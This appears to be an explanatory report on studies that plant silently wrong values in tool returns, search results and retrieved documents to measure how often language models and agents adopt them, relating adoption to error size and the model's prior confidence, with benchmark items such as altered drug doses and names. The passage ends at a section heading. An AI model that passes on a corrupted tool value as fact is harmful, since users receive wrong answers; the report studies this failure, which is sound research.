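# How error size and a model's confidence predict whether it accepts a wrong tool value

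## What does it mean to accept a wrong tool value, and how are error size and confidence measured?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. On its own it can draw only on its training, so it is a poor source of recent news and unreliable at long calculations. Developers therefore connect models to tools such as search engines, calculators, code runners, databases, and sometimes other language models. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result, called the *tool return*, to the text the model reads next.

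Some tool failures are easy to spot. If a model sends a calculator "15 x 58" with a letter x in place of the multiplication sign, the calculator returns an error message, and the model can fix the request. In other cases the request is valid, but the calculator returns a wrong number in its usual format. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), an early study built around a broken calculator, calls such errors "silent". *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) makes the same distinction between a tool that reports an error and one that returns a well-formed wrong value. A *silent fault* is a wrong return that nothing marks as wrong except the value itself.

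In an invented example, a user asks a model for 4 × 13 − 12, and the model passes the expression to a calculator. The correct result is 40, but a bug makes the calculator return 44, 80, or 4,000. If it returns 44 and the model answers "44", the model has accepted a silent fault.

A person with only a rough idea of the answer would probably accept 44 but reject 4,000, since 4 × 13 is not much over 50. A person who had just worked out the answer would reject all three values. We might therefore guess that a wrong value is accepted when it is close to the correct one, or when the recipient is unsure of the answer. To test either guess on a language model, we need to plant errors, measure their size, and measure how confident the model was beforehand.

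### The basic experiment

Researchers who waited for tools to break by themselves would seldom know the true value, let alone the size of the error. They break the tools on purpose instead. The designs differ in detail but mostly run in this order:

1. Ask the question without the tool. The reply is the model's *prior answer*. Say it is 40.
2. Take the correct return and change the value by a known amount, so that 40 becomes 44. Leave everything else in the return as it was.
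3. Ask the same question again, now with the altered return.
4. Compare the final answer with the true value and with the planted one. An answer of 44 counts as adopted, 40 as resisted, and anything else (42, say) as neither.

The second step is harder for a search engine than for a calculator, because the true answer may appear in several results, including their titles and web addresses. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, had a second language model rewrite the search results around the wrong value, and discarded any result that still contained the right one. In their calculation tasks, they also kept the error factor fixed for each problem, so that a model running the same code twice would get the same wrong number and not be alerted to the error by a changing result.

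The fourth step also involves choices that are easy to miss. "Neither" includes new errors, refusals, and replies that offer both values without picking one. Yang and colleagues label that last kind a blend, use another label for output with no readable answer, and don't count either label as adoption. A study that counted blends as adoptions would report higher adoption rates from the same replies.

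A careful design also needs runs in which the tool is right, because a model that ignored its tools altogether would do very well on a test made only of planted errors. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) puts the altered value in a retrieved document (a text placed in the prompt) rather than in a tool return. To catch models that ignore the document, it includes questions that the model gets wrong on its own and the document gets right.

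In this report, a model accepts a wrong tool value when it uses that value in its answer, whether or not it could have caught the error. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) tests three abilities with separate prompts: generating an answer without seeing an outside value, checking a supplied value when asked to judge it, and using a supplied value when asked the original question. Acceptance concerns the third ability. A model might judge 44 to be wrong when asked directly and still answer "44" when asked for the sum.

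### Adoption rate and override rate

The *adoption rate* is the share of cases in which a wrong value the model has seen becomes its final answer. A high adoption rate doesn't by itself show poor judgment, because people give models tools to supply information the models lack. If a model has no information about who won last night's match and a search engine returns the wrong team, that team is a reasonable answer.

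For that reason, Yang and colleagues also report the *override rate*, which is the adoption rate on only the items that the model answers correctly without the tool. It measures how often the tool's wrong value replaces an answer the model would have gotten right.

The adoption rate and the override rate can differ widely. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly on its own, then sees a wrong tool value on all 100 and adopts it on 50. Its adoption rate is 50%, but its override rate depends on how many of those 50 adoptions replaced a correct answer. If 10 did, and the other 40 were on questions it had not answered correctly, the override rate is 10 out of 60, or 17%. If 45 did, it is 45 out of 60, or 75%.

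The phrase "answers correctly" is the weak point in the override rate, because models vary from one run to the next and a correct reply can be lucky. In their main experiments, Yang and colleagues require at least two correct replies out of three, which filters out only a little of the luck. A model with a 30% chance of getting a question right passes this test about 22% of the time, compared with 30% for a single try. An override also isn't always a bad decision. If a tool is right 99 times in 100 and the model 9 times in 10, deferring to the tool is a sound policy, even though the model will occasionally accept a silent fault.

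### How far off is the wrong value?

*Deviation* is the distance between the corrupted value and the true one, and there is more than one way to measure it.

The *absolute difference* is the distance between the wrong value and the correct one. If the correct value is 40, then 44 is off by 4. The *ratio* is the wrong value divided by the correct one, so 44 is off by a factor of 1.1 and 4,000 by a factor of 100. Researchers usually take the logarithm of the ratio so that doubling and halving the correct value count as errors of the same size. The ratios for 80 and 20 are 2 and 0.5, and their base-10 logarithms are 0.30 and −0.30.

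The number of *changed characters*, also known as Levenshtein distance, counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one value into the other when both are treated as strings. The last measure is the *category*, or kind, of error. For numbers, Sun and colleagues use three categories: replacing a digit, shifting the magnitude by adding or removing digits, and flipping the sign.

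Here is the invented case under all four measures, with three more wrong returns added.

| Return (true value 40) | Absolute difference | Ratio | Size of log₁₀ ratio | Changed characters | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 1 | 0.975 | 0.01 | 2 | none of the three |
| 44 | 4 | 1.1 | 0.04 | 1 | digit replaced |
| 20 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 1 | digit replaced |
| 80 | 40 | 2 | 0.30 | 1 | digit replaced |
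| −40 | 80 | −1 | undefined | 1 | sign flipped |
| 4,000 | 3,960 | 100 | 2.00 | 2 | magnitude shifted |

Which wrong values count as *near misses* depends on the measure. By subtraction, 39 is the closest of the six to the true value, 40. By changed characters, it is as far away as 4,000 (leaving out the comma), because both of its digits differ. The return −40 is only one added character from the true value, but it is 80 away on the number line, twice as far as the return 80. It also has no log ratio, since a negative number has no ordinary logarithm. Yang and colleagues handle the sign separately. They multiply or divide the true value by 1 + *p*/100, and then flip the sign or leave it. On their scale, 44 is an error of *p* = 10, 80 is *p* = 100 and 4,000 is *p* = 9,900.

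None of the distance measures shows whether an error is easy to catch. The last digit of 4 × 13 − 12 must be 0, and you can tell this without finishing the calculation. So 44 fails a quick check that 80, 20 and 4,000 all pass, although it is the smallest error of the four. To separate error size from ease of detection, Kawada and Kellis build their wrong values in pairs at matched distances from the correct answer, with only one value in each pair keeping the correct last digit.

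The right measure of error size also depends on the type of value. Ratios suit drug doses and populations but not calendar years, where a 1% error in the year 2000 is already 20 years, so Wu and colleagues shift years by a fixed number instead. Errors in names and places can't be measured numerically, so the researchers rank categories of error by judgement, from a similar real name to an absurd invented one. This ranking orders the errors but doesn't show how much larger one is than another.

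A large deviation is not necessarily harmful. Sun and colleagues write the distance between a tool's output and the correct output as *d*(*o*, *o*\*) and set a threshold *ε* below which the error does not harm the task. Suppose a tool counts passengers to check whether they fit on a bus with 50 seats. If there are 40 passengers, a count of 44 does no harm, but a count of 80 leads someone to book a second bus they don't need.

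### How sure was the model?

*Confidence* here means how sure the model is of its prior answer, before any return arrives. Researchers measure it in three main ways.

The first is token probability. A model writes in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words and numbers, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose it writes 40 as two tokens, "4" with probability 0.9 and then "0" with probability 0.4. The whole answer has probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Long answers multiply more terms and so score lower for no good reason, and the usual remedy is the geometric mean over the *n* tokens of the answer:

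$$c = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t\right)^{1/n} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_t\right)$$

For the example this gives √0.36 = 0.6.

The token probability of an answer depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, scored identical answers after different lead-in texts and found that the lead-in changed both the scores and their ranking. This makes sense for arithmetic, because a model that has just written "52 − 12 =" will put nearly all its probability on 40, however low that probability was right after the question. A study that reports token probability without the prompt therefore omits part of the measurement.

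Researchers can measure a model's confidence by how often its answers agree across repeated samples. This requires no access to the model's probabilities, which commercial services do not always expose (*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, 2025). The researcher asks the same question many times, with some randomness in the sampling, and counts how often each answer appears. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) defines the estimated probability of an answer as its share of the samples. If ten samples give 40 seven times, 48 twice and 44 once, the model's confidence in 40 is 0.7.

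Agreement among a model's answers is different from accuracy. Kawada and Kellis also draw repeated samples, 48 per question, but they record the share that is correct and call it competence. If a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, its agreement is perfect but its competence is zero.

Stated confidence is the simplest of the three measures. The model is asked for its answer and the probability that the answer is right. A related measure, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to the word "True" when shown its own answer. These methods can give different results for the same model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement, stated confidence and P(True) on the same questions and found that none was reliable enough to be the only basis for deciding when a model should decline to answer.

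*Support* is the probability that the model gave to a particular value before it was shown that value. It is similar to confidence, but each question has only one confidence figure and a separate support figure for each possible answer. For example, before the calculator returns anything, a model might put 0.6 on 40, 0.2 on 44 and almost nothing on 4,000. Its confidence in its prior answer is then 0.6, and the support for 44 is 0.2.

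### Reading a dose-response curve

The term *dose-response curve* comes from pharmacology, where it plots the share of patients who respond to a drug against the dose. Here the vertical axis shows the adoption rate, and the horizontal axis shows either deviation or confidence. Researchers often fit a straight line through the points and report its height and slope.

Suppose three hypothetical models each answer many questions in which the tool's value is wrong by a factor of 1.1, 2 or 100, the factors that turn 40 into 44, 80 and 4,000. Model A adopts 80%, 70% and 20% of the wrong values. Plotted against error size on a logarithmic axis, its line starts high and drops by about 30 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the error. Model B adopts 80% at every size, so its line starts just as high but stays flat. Model C adopts 40%, 35% and 10%, so its line starts low and slopes gently,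 because it resists most wrong values at every size. The height of the line at small errors shows how often a model adopts a near miss, and the slope shows how much that rate falls as the error grows.

The researcher sorts questions into bins by the model's confidence and plots the adoption rate in each bin. A slope of −0.3 means adoption falls by 3 percentage points for every 10-point rise in confidence.

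A straight line fitted to acceptance rate against error size can mislead. If a model accepts every value that is off by up to a factor of ten and none beyond that, the line shows a gradual decline instead of a sudden drop. The measure of error size also matters. With absolute difference, the points for 44 and 80 are close together and the point for 4,000 is far from both, so the slope depends almost entirely on that last point.

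The two kinds of curve also differ as evidence, because the experimenter controls the deviation but not the model's confidence. The experimenter can put 44 and 4,000 into the same question with the same wording, whereas confidence depends on the question. Questions that leave a model unsure tend to be harder and more obscure, so when a curve falls as confidence rises, differences between the questions may explain part of the slope.

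## What did the first controlled study of both predictors find?

*ClashEval* (2024) was the first controlled study to relate a model's acceptance of wrong information to both the size of the error and the model's confidence. Wu and colleagues found that models adopted small errors more often than large ones, and that they followed the retrieved document more often when their prior answer had a low token probability. Both patterns were much stronger in some models and subjects than in others.

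Earlier researchers had asked the simpler question of whether a model follows a document or what it learned in training when the two conflict. Two studies had nearly opposite results.

### Memory against documents before *ClashEval*

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages that contained the answer to a question and replaced the answer with another name, date or number. In one example, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a passage about America's entry into the First World War. The model still answered "Germany" when asked whom the United States had fought.

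The study's models were small by today's standards, and each was trained to answer questions from a passage. The main model rarely gave the substituted answer in much more than half of cases. It went back to the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and a model trained on news questions did so in up to 75%. Larger models relied more on memory. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, the original answer's share rose from under 15% in the smallest model to at least 50% in the largest, counting only replies that gave either the original or the substitute.

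Longpre and colleagues also ran an early test of deviation, measured by category. On familiar questions, when they replaced a number or date with something of the wrong kind, such as a person's name, the model kept its original answer at least 83% of the time. On unfamiliar questions, the model rarely answered from memory, however absurd the substitute.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, thought that crude editing explained much of this stubbornness. If an edit replaces "Washington D.C." with "London" in a sentence about the American capital and its Washington Monument, the rest of the sentence still points to Washington. They had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting an answer that contradicted the tested model's own, and most models then followed the passage. When GPT-4 saw two such passages and none supporting its remembered answer, it kept that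 answer in 8.9% of the replies that chose between the two answers. With one passage for each answer, it kept its remembered answer 65.4% of the time.

Neither group had changed a number by measured steps or plotted acceptance against the probability of the prior answer. Wu and colleagues did both.

### The questions and the planted errors

The researchers report that the benchmark has 1,294 questions, but their figures for the six domains add up to 1,278. They collected pages from a medical reference site, the Associated Press and Wikipedia, and had GPT-4o write questions from them. They then made several wrong versions of each answer.

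| Domain | Questions | Wrong versions of each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Drug dosages | 249 | Ten: the true value times 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3, 5 or 10 |
| News | 238 | The same ten multipliers |
| Olympic records | 191 | The same ten multipliers |
| Years | 200 | Ten: shifts of up to 100 years either way, in steps of 20 |
| Names | 200 | Three: slight, significant, comical |
| Places | 200 | Three: slight, significant, comical |

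The name Bob Green becomes Rob Greene in the slight alteration, Bilgorn Grevalle in the significant one, and Blob Lawnface in the comical one. Miami becomes Fort Lauderdale, Marisole and Miameme, respectively. The study includes nearly 10,000 altered documents.

One of the dosage questions asks for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for agitation in adults. The reference answer is 30 mg, and the model's prior answer was 20 mg. The model kept that answer when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, but switched to 45 mg when the document gave 45 mg. The switch counts as an adoption but not an override, because the prior answer was already wrong.

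### How often models gave up a right answer

Wu and colleagues tested six models from that year. The table covers only cases where the model's prior answer was right and the document was wrong, so its first column of figures is the override rate. The last column is a measure the researchers call "context bias".

| Model | Took the document's wrong answer | Kept its right answer | Gave neither | "Context bias" |
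|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 10.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 16.3% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 12.2% | 24.5% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 26.3% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 6.5% | 30.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 13.7% | 31.3% |

According to the paper's abstract, models override their own correct knowledge "over 60% of the time", but this is true only of the two OpenAI models. Claude Opus did so about half as often as GPT-4o.

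Claude Opus was much better than GPT-4o at rejecting wrong documents, and it accepted correct ones about as often. When the document was right and the prior answer wrong, Opus took the document's answer 90.1% of the time and GPT-4o 90.3%. All six models kept a wrong prior answer against a correct document only 4% to 7% of the time. Their usual mistake was to replace a correct prior answer with a wrong one from the document.

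Llama-3 took the wrong value less often than GPT-4o, but it also kept its right answer less often, because in about a quarter of cases the document led it to give a third answer. It therefore helps to count replies that match neither the wrong value nor the right answer.

The "context bias" figure for every model is half its override rate, but Wu and colleagues define context bias as a probability given that the document is wrong and the prior answer is right, which would make it at least as large as the override rate. The paper's accuracy figures suggest that it used a different denominator. GPT-4o answered correctly in 32.7% of the cases where only its prior answer was right and in 90.3% of those where only the document was right. The unweighted average is 61.5%, exactly the overall accuracy reported for GPT-4o. The same calculation matches the reported accuracy of the other five models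 to within rounding.

The researchers seem to have given equal weight to both kinds of case and divided by the total. Out of 200 cases, 100 would have a wrong document, and GPT-4o would adopt about 61 of the wrong answers. Dividing by 100 gives the override rate of 60.8%, and dividing by 200 gives the context bias of 30.4%. The override rate is the better figure for comparing *ClashEval* with later studies.

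### Adoption falls as the error grows

For the first dose-response curve, Wu and colleagues plotted how often a model preferred the document's answer against the size of the change to that answer. They measured the change as a log ratio, in years or by category, depending on the domain. They then fitted a straight line for each domain.

The lines slope down, and models that did better on the benchmark overall had lower, steeper lines. At the same size of error, Claude Opus followed wrong documents 30% less often than GPT-4o.

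The paper leaves some doubt about which answer the plotted deviations are measured from. The text describes the distance between the document's value and the model's prior answer, but the plot caption describes the distance from the reference answer. These are the same when the prior answer is right. They differ in the olanzapine example, where 12 mg is 0.4 times the reference answer but 0.6 times the model's prior answer.

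Assuming a linear relationship is also a strong assumption for names and places. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval Supplemental Material*, code the three alterations as 1, 2 and 3, which treats the change from Rob Greene to Bilgorn Grevalle as equal to the change from Bilgorn Grevalle to Blob Lawnface. The downward trend is still informative, but the slope has no clear unit.

### Adoption falls as confidence rises

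For the second curve, the researchers divided the prior answer's token probability into ten equal bins from 0 to 1. The model preferred the document less often as this probability rose in all six domains, with slopes from −0.1 to −0.45.

Suppose a model adopts the document's answer 95% of the time when it gave its prior answer a probability of 0.1. With a slope of −0.45, the steepest of these lines, raising that probability to 0.9 would lower adoption by 36 percentage points (0.8 × 45), to 59%. A model that was nearly sure of its answer could therefore still give it up more often than not. With a slope of −0.1, the same rise in probability would lower adoption by only 8 points.

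Confidence mattered more in domains such as dates and less in domains such as news. The researchers based the news questions on stories from late March 2024, choosing questions that a model couldn't properly answer without the document.

The slope also varies with the model, not just the subject. An earlier version of the paper gives separate figures for GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B, a small open model. On the same dosage questions, the slope was −0.20 for GPT-3.5 and −0.82 for Mistral-7B. Across subjects, GPT-3.5's slopes ranged from −0.09 on Olympic records to −0.71 on dates.

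The wording of the prompt also affected how often the model adopted the retrieved value. The standard prompt told the model to use the retrieved text to answer the question. Wu and colleagues also tried GPT-4 with a strict prompt, which forbade it to rely on its own knowledge, and a loose one, which asked it to consider the text but use reasonable judgment. GPT-4 followed the document less often under the loose prompt than under the strict one, and its adoption rate fell more steeply as its confidence rose. A model that repeats a wrong value under the strict prompt is following its instructions, so an adoption rate is hard to interpret without knowing the prompt.

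Token probability is also a poor guide to whether the prior answer is right. On the questions about names, GPT-4o gave its prior answers a mean probability of 0.847, but only 44.5% of them were correct. A model this overconfident will sometimes keep a wrong answer when the document is correct, and its token probability doesn't distinguish these cases from those where it rightly rejects a wrong document. The downward curve therefore describes how models behave, but doesn't show that they resist the right documents.

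### Using the probabilities to choose an answer

A model's probabilities carry some information even if the model is overconfident, and Wu and colleagues tried to use it. Longpre and colleagues had earlier found a hint of this information. On questions from the training data, their model was less confident in its answer with the altered passage than with the original in 74% of cases. They suggested that a system might decline to answer when its confidence was low, but pointed out that this only replaces wrong answers with missing ones.

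The correction in *ClashEval* chooses between two answers, one that the model gives without the document and one that it gives with it. The method compares the mean token probability of each answer and uses the one given without the document if its probability is higher. Otherwise, it keeps the answer given with the document.

Comparing the raw probabilities tends to favor the answer given with a document, even when the document is wrong. Probabilities for prior answers spread over the whole range, while probabilities for answers given with a document cluster near 1, probably because the model can copy the value from the text. In the calibrated form of the correction, the researchers instead compare percentiles, which rank each probability only against others of its own kind.

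In a hypothetical case, a model gives its prior answer a probability of 0.7 and the document's answer 0.95. Comparing these raw probabilities selects the document's answer. But if 0.7 is higher than 70% of all the model's prior probabilities, and 0.95 is higher than only 30% of its probabilities with a document, comparing percentiles selects the prior answer.

For GPT-4o, the calibrated correction raised accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4% and cut context bias from 30.4% to 10.7%. But it also raised *prior bias*, the rate at which the model keeps its own wrong answer when the document is right, from 2.1% to 8.5%. Going back to the prior answer at random, often enough to produce the same prior bias, would have lowered accuracy below the uncorrected 61.5%, so the gain depended on the probabilities.

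Whether the correction is worth using depends on how often documents are wrong. Doubling the bias figures undoes the halving described above and gives separate rates for wrong and right documents. The correction lowered adoption from about 61% to 21% when the document was wrong, but raised the share of stubborn mistakes from about 4% to 17% when the document was right. It therefore prevents about 39 errors per 100 wrong documents and causes about 13 per 100 right ones.

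A conflict is a case where either the document or the model's prior answer is right, but not both. If the share of replies matching neither answer stays the same, the correction's gains and losses balance when the document is wrong in about one conflict in four. In a well-kept drug database, the document is right in nearly all conflicts, so the correction would do more harm than good.

It also has practical drawbacks. It requires two replies to each question, earlier answers for calculating the percentiles, and a provider that reveals token probabilities. Wu and colleagues couldn't get those probabilities for Claude or Gemini, so they had no confidence curve for Claude Opus, the model that resisted wrong documents best.

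### How far the results carry

The equal weighting of right and wrong documents affects the ranking of models too. Claude Opus scores 74.3% on the benchmark and GPT-4o scores 61.5%. If only 5% of the conflicts had a wrong document, the same underlying rates would give Opus 88.5% and GPT-4o 87.4%, a gap of about one point. The weighting doesn't affect the override rates, because each question came in a separate prompt and a model couldn't adjust to the unusually high share of wrong documents.

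The reference answers are another weak spot. GPT-4o wrote the questions and the researchers filtered them, but at least one odd item got through and appears among the paper's examples. It gives 49.45 seconds as the Olympic record for the 10,000 metres in speed skating, which would require an average speed of over 700 kilometres an hour. The tenfold "error" is 8 minutes and 10 seconds, and the model adopted it. That is an extreme deviation on the benchmark's scale, but it is a more believable time than the reference answer. A few such items wouldn't overturn the overall pattern, but they add noise and show that distance from the reference answer is only a proxy for implausibility.

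A more serious difficulty, related to Xie and colleagues' point about incoherent text, is that a larger change is more likely to clash with the sentences around it. GPT-4o wrote the altered excerpts for dosages and news, and in the other domains the researchers put the new value into the original text. On a question about when the congressman Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a House committee, the model adopted the altered year 1965 but rejected 2053. It may have rejected 2053 because it compared the year with its own answer, 1975, because the year lies in the future, or because it doesn't fit the other dates in the article. The deviation curve combines all of these reasons.

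Wu and colleagues also fitted the two predictors separately. Since every question appeared with the full range of errors for its domain, differences in confidence can't account for the effect of error size. But the separate fits can't show how the two predictors work together. A confident model might resist errors of every size a little more than an unsure one, or it might resist only large errors better and be just as likely to accept small ones. These two cases call for different safeguards, and we would need to plot adoption against both predictors at once to tell which is right.

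Differences between the questions, such as the popularity of their subjects, may explain part of the slope, as with any confidence curve. Xie and colleagues found that when models saw a passage for each side, they held to their remembered answers more firmly on popular subjects. The slopes in *ClashEval* don't separate the effect of popularity from that of confidence.

The researchers pasted each document into the prompt, and the main experiments used one document at a time. This resembles a search system that fetches a page before the model starts to write. A model with a calculator or a code runner chooses the request, receives the result as the answer to its own query, and can run the query again if the result looks odd. It might trust such a result more than a pasted page, or check it more carefully. Only experiments with real tool calls, such as those Yang and colleagues ran in 2026,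 can show which it does.

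## Does the pattern hold for agents that call their own tools?

An *agent* is a language model that decides when to call a tool, what input to give it, and whether to call it again. Yang and colleagues tested 14 models as agents and found that the *ClashEval* pattern holds only in part. All 14 adopted plausible wrong values more often than wildly implausible ones. But in web search, adoption didn't fall steadily as the values became less plausible, and in calculations some models accepted enormous errors almost as readily as small ones.

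### Three tools and their planted errors

The agents answered 418 factual questions using a web search that returned up to five results per call. They summarized 45 documents they didn't see, using reports from a sub-agent, which is a second language model. They also did 300 one-step calculations using a tool that runs Python code. The researchers ran each condition three times per model and chose the errors in advance, so all 14 models faced the same ones.

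| Tool | Level | What the researchers planted | Mean adoption rate | Mean override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | P1 | A real answer that was once right or is easy to confuse with the right one | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Web search | P2 | The right answer to a different question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Web search | P3 | An invented name, or an absurd number or date | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | P1 | A false claim in place of a main claim | 40.1% | 26.8% |
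| Sub-agent | P2 | A false claim added to the true ones | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code executor | P1 | A number off by 1% to 100% | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Code executor | P2 | A number off by 101% to 10,000% | 24.5% | 22.7% |

The labels P1 and P2 mean something different for each tool, and they refer to the numerical size of the error only in the code task. A false claim added to a summary is not a bigger error than one that replaces a true claim, so the sub-agent figures can't show an effect of error size.

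Adoption rates varied widely between models. For plausible errors in search, they ranged from 41.1% for Gemini-3.7-flash to 83.4% for GPT-5.4-nano. In code, they ranged from 4.9% for Muse-Glimmer-30B to 60.4% for GPT-5.4-nano. No model resisted errors from all three tools. Muse-Glimmer-30B almost never accepted a wrong calculation, but it adopted 67.7% of the plausible wrong search answers.

The agents filtered out some of their tools' errors. Six of the models also received correct returns under the same instructions. The true claim appeared in 68.1% of their summaries when the sub-agent's report was right, and the false claim appeared in 39.0% when it was wrong, so a false claim still appeared more than half as often as a true one. In the code task, the same six models answered correctly 99.8% of the time when the output was correct and adopted 40.2% of the plausible wrong values.

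The adoption rates for search and code have different denominators. The search rates include only runs in which the agent received the planted value, while the code rates include every scheduled run, even any in which the agent never ran code and so never saw a wrong value. In a separate set of runs with correct tool output, GPT-OSS-20B received no output on 52 of 300 problems. If this happened as often in the main test, its 54.6% adoption rate understates how often it accepted a wrong value it had seen.

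### In search, an invented name does better than an unrelated fact

One question asked who the chancellor of Germany is. The plausible wrong answer was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. The invented one was "Teslan Fengrave", and the unrelated one was "11", the right answer to another question in the set. None of the altered search results contained the right answer, so an agent that searched again found no contradiction.

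Agents adopted invented answers about three times as often as unrelated ones, and the three levels came in the same order for all 14 models. Strangeness alone doesn't seem to explain rejection, because the invented person doesn't exist at all. The likely reason for the difference is that "Teslan Fengrave" is at least a person's name, while an unrelated answer such as 11 is not. Someone with an unfamiliar name could have become chancellor after the agent's training ended.

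This is largely consistent with the older experiments. The altered names in *ClashEval*, from Rob Greene to Blob Lawnface, were all still names. The search results show the same decline among answers of the right type, from 68.0% for a confusable real answer to 36.9% for an invented one. Answers of the wrong type do worse still, as Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 when they replaced dates and numbers with people's names. A single scale from "near" to "far" can't capture both effects, because an absurd value can still be of the right type and a real one can be of the wrong type.

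The comparison is only suggestive. The unrelated answers were assigned without regard to type, so some may have had the right type by chance. The invented group also mixes names with absurd numbers, such as 54543 in place of the year 1971. A stricter test would plant a real person, an invented person, a real number and an invented number on the same question.

Even the rate for unrelated answers is high. Agents gave an answer that belonged to a different question in 12.6% of runs. The rate fell to 6.6% on questions the models could answer correctly without search.

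### In calculations, the sign matters more than the size

Of the three tasks, the code task comes closest to measuring how adoption changes with error size, although it compares only two groups of errors. The median factor by which an error changed the correct result was about 1.1 for the smaller errors and about 11 for the larger ones. This roughly tenfold increase lowered mean adoption by only 11 percentage points.

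The drop varied between models:

| Model | Adoption, errors of 1–100% | Adoption, errors of 101–10,000% |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-flash | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 20.4% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 52.2% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.8% | 40.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.0% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 60.4% | 54.7% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 4.9% | 4.8% |

Error size made almost no difference to Muse-Glimmer-30B, which rejected nearly all wrong values, and little difference to GPT-5.4-nano, which accepted more than half of them. Lack of skill doesn't explain GPT-5.4-nano's high acceptance, because it solved 93.6% of these problems without a tool, and its override rates (60.2% and 54.8%) were nearly the same as its adoption rates.

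Extra reasoning did not consistently reduce adoption of wrong tool values. Yang and colleagues ran two Qwen models with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. For the larger model, thinking roughly halved adoption of both the smaller and the larger errors. For Qwen3-30B, it lowered adoption of the smaller errors from 52.2% to 39.4%, but adoption of the larger ones rose from 26.8% to 30.9%, a difference small enough that it could be chance.

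The design blurs the effect of error size because the researchers reversed the sign of half the planted numbers at both levels. In an example from their prompts, the model must find the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5, which is about 7.05. With a 10% error, the executor might return 7.75 or −7.75. These count as errors of the same size, although a number above 1 can't have a negative logarithm in this base.

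Among the smaller errors, models adopted 56.3% of the values that kept the right sign and 14.7% of those that didn't. This 42-point gap is nearly four times the gap between small and large errors. The gap also varied by model. Gemma-4-31B adopted no sign-reversed values, while GPT-5.4-nano adopted 43.8% of them.

The published breakdown by sign covers only the smaller errors, but the average adoption rate for larger errors, 24.5%, limits what their breakdown could be. If models adopted large sign-reversed values as often as small ones, at 14.7%, they must have adopted large values with the right sign 34.3% of the time, 22 points below the 56.3% for small ones. If they instead rejected every large sign-reversed value, that rate would be 49.0%, a drop of only 7 points. The true effect of size on values with the right sign is therefore a drop of between 7 and 22 points, unless larger errors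 made models more likely to accept a reversed sign.

Some individual results are more extreme than the averages. GPT-OSS-120B adopted the wrong value for every logarithm, including the half with a reversed sign. Gemma-4-31B adopted 48% of the planted values for powers. It never accepted a value with a reversed sign, so it must have accepted nearly every wrong power with the correct sign.

### What the models could do without the tool

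Yang and colleagues didn't measure confidence, so their experiment has no direct counterpart to the confidence curve in *ClashEval*. But they did group the items by how likely models are to get them right unaided. The table shows results for P1 errors, pooled across all 14 models.

| Tool | Items | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Facts that never change | 59.7% | 53.9% |
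| Web search | Facts that change slowly | 66.1% | 53.6% |
| Web search | Facts that change fast | 76.6% | 56.1% |
| Sub-agent | Papers published before the models' training data ended | 24.0% | 18.8% |
| Sub-agent | Nineteenth-century novels | 40.8% | 39.3% |
| Sub-agent | Papers published after it ended | 55.4% | 49.4% |
| Code executor | Addition | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| Code executor | Modulo (the remainder after division) | 15.8% | 15.8% |
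| Code executor | Division | 36.6% | 36.4% |
| Code executor | Multiplication | 42.7% | 42.1% |
| Code executor | Powers | 48.0% | 43.8% |
| Code executor | Logarithms | 57.1% | 57.7% |

In search, models adopted wrong answers more often for facts that change faster, but the override rate, which is how often a model gives up an answer it has shown it knows, barely changed. It was a little more than half for both permanent and recent facts. Without a tool, all 14 models could say that the first animal to orbit the Earth was Laika, the Soviet dog. After reading altered search results, several answered "Albert II", a monkey that flew into space on an American rocket in 1949 but did not reach orbit.

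Part of the rise in adoption may come from outdated knowledge rather than deference. Some of the plausible wrong answers used to be correct, and a model whose training ended before the fact changed might give the old answer without a tool. If the researchers planted that answer, the run would count as an adoption even though the search results had no effect. The override rate excludes such cases.

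We can still use the averages to roughly compare known and unknown items. In search, models answered about 55% of the questions correctly on their own and adopted 56.4% of the wrong values on those. Since the overall rate was 68.0%, they must have adopted roughly 82% on the rest. The same calculation for the code task gives about 47% on problems the models couldn't solve, against 33.5% on those they could. Models defer more when they lack the answer, in line with *ClashEval*, but having the answer reduces adoption much less than one would expect. This comparison also uses correctness only as a proxy for confidence.

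Knowledge explains the differences between operations less well. Within most operations, the override rate almost equals the adoption rate, so whether a model could solve the problem unaided made no visible difference. Yet models gave up right answers more than three times as often in multiplication as in addition. Without the sign reversals, the gap widens to 64.4% for multiplication against 20.5% for addition. The effort of checking may explain this better than ability. A model can add two six-digit numbers in a line of text, but multiplying them takes many steps, which a model with a tool may skip.

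### Stronger models and longer tasks

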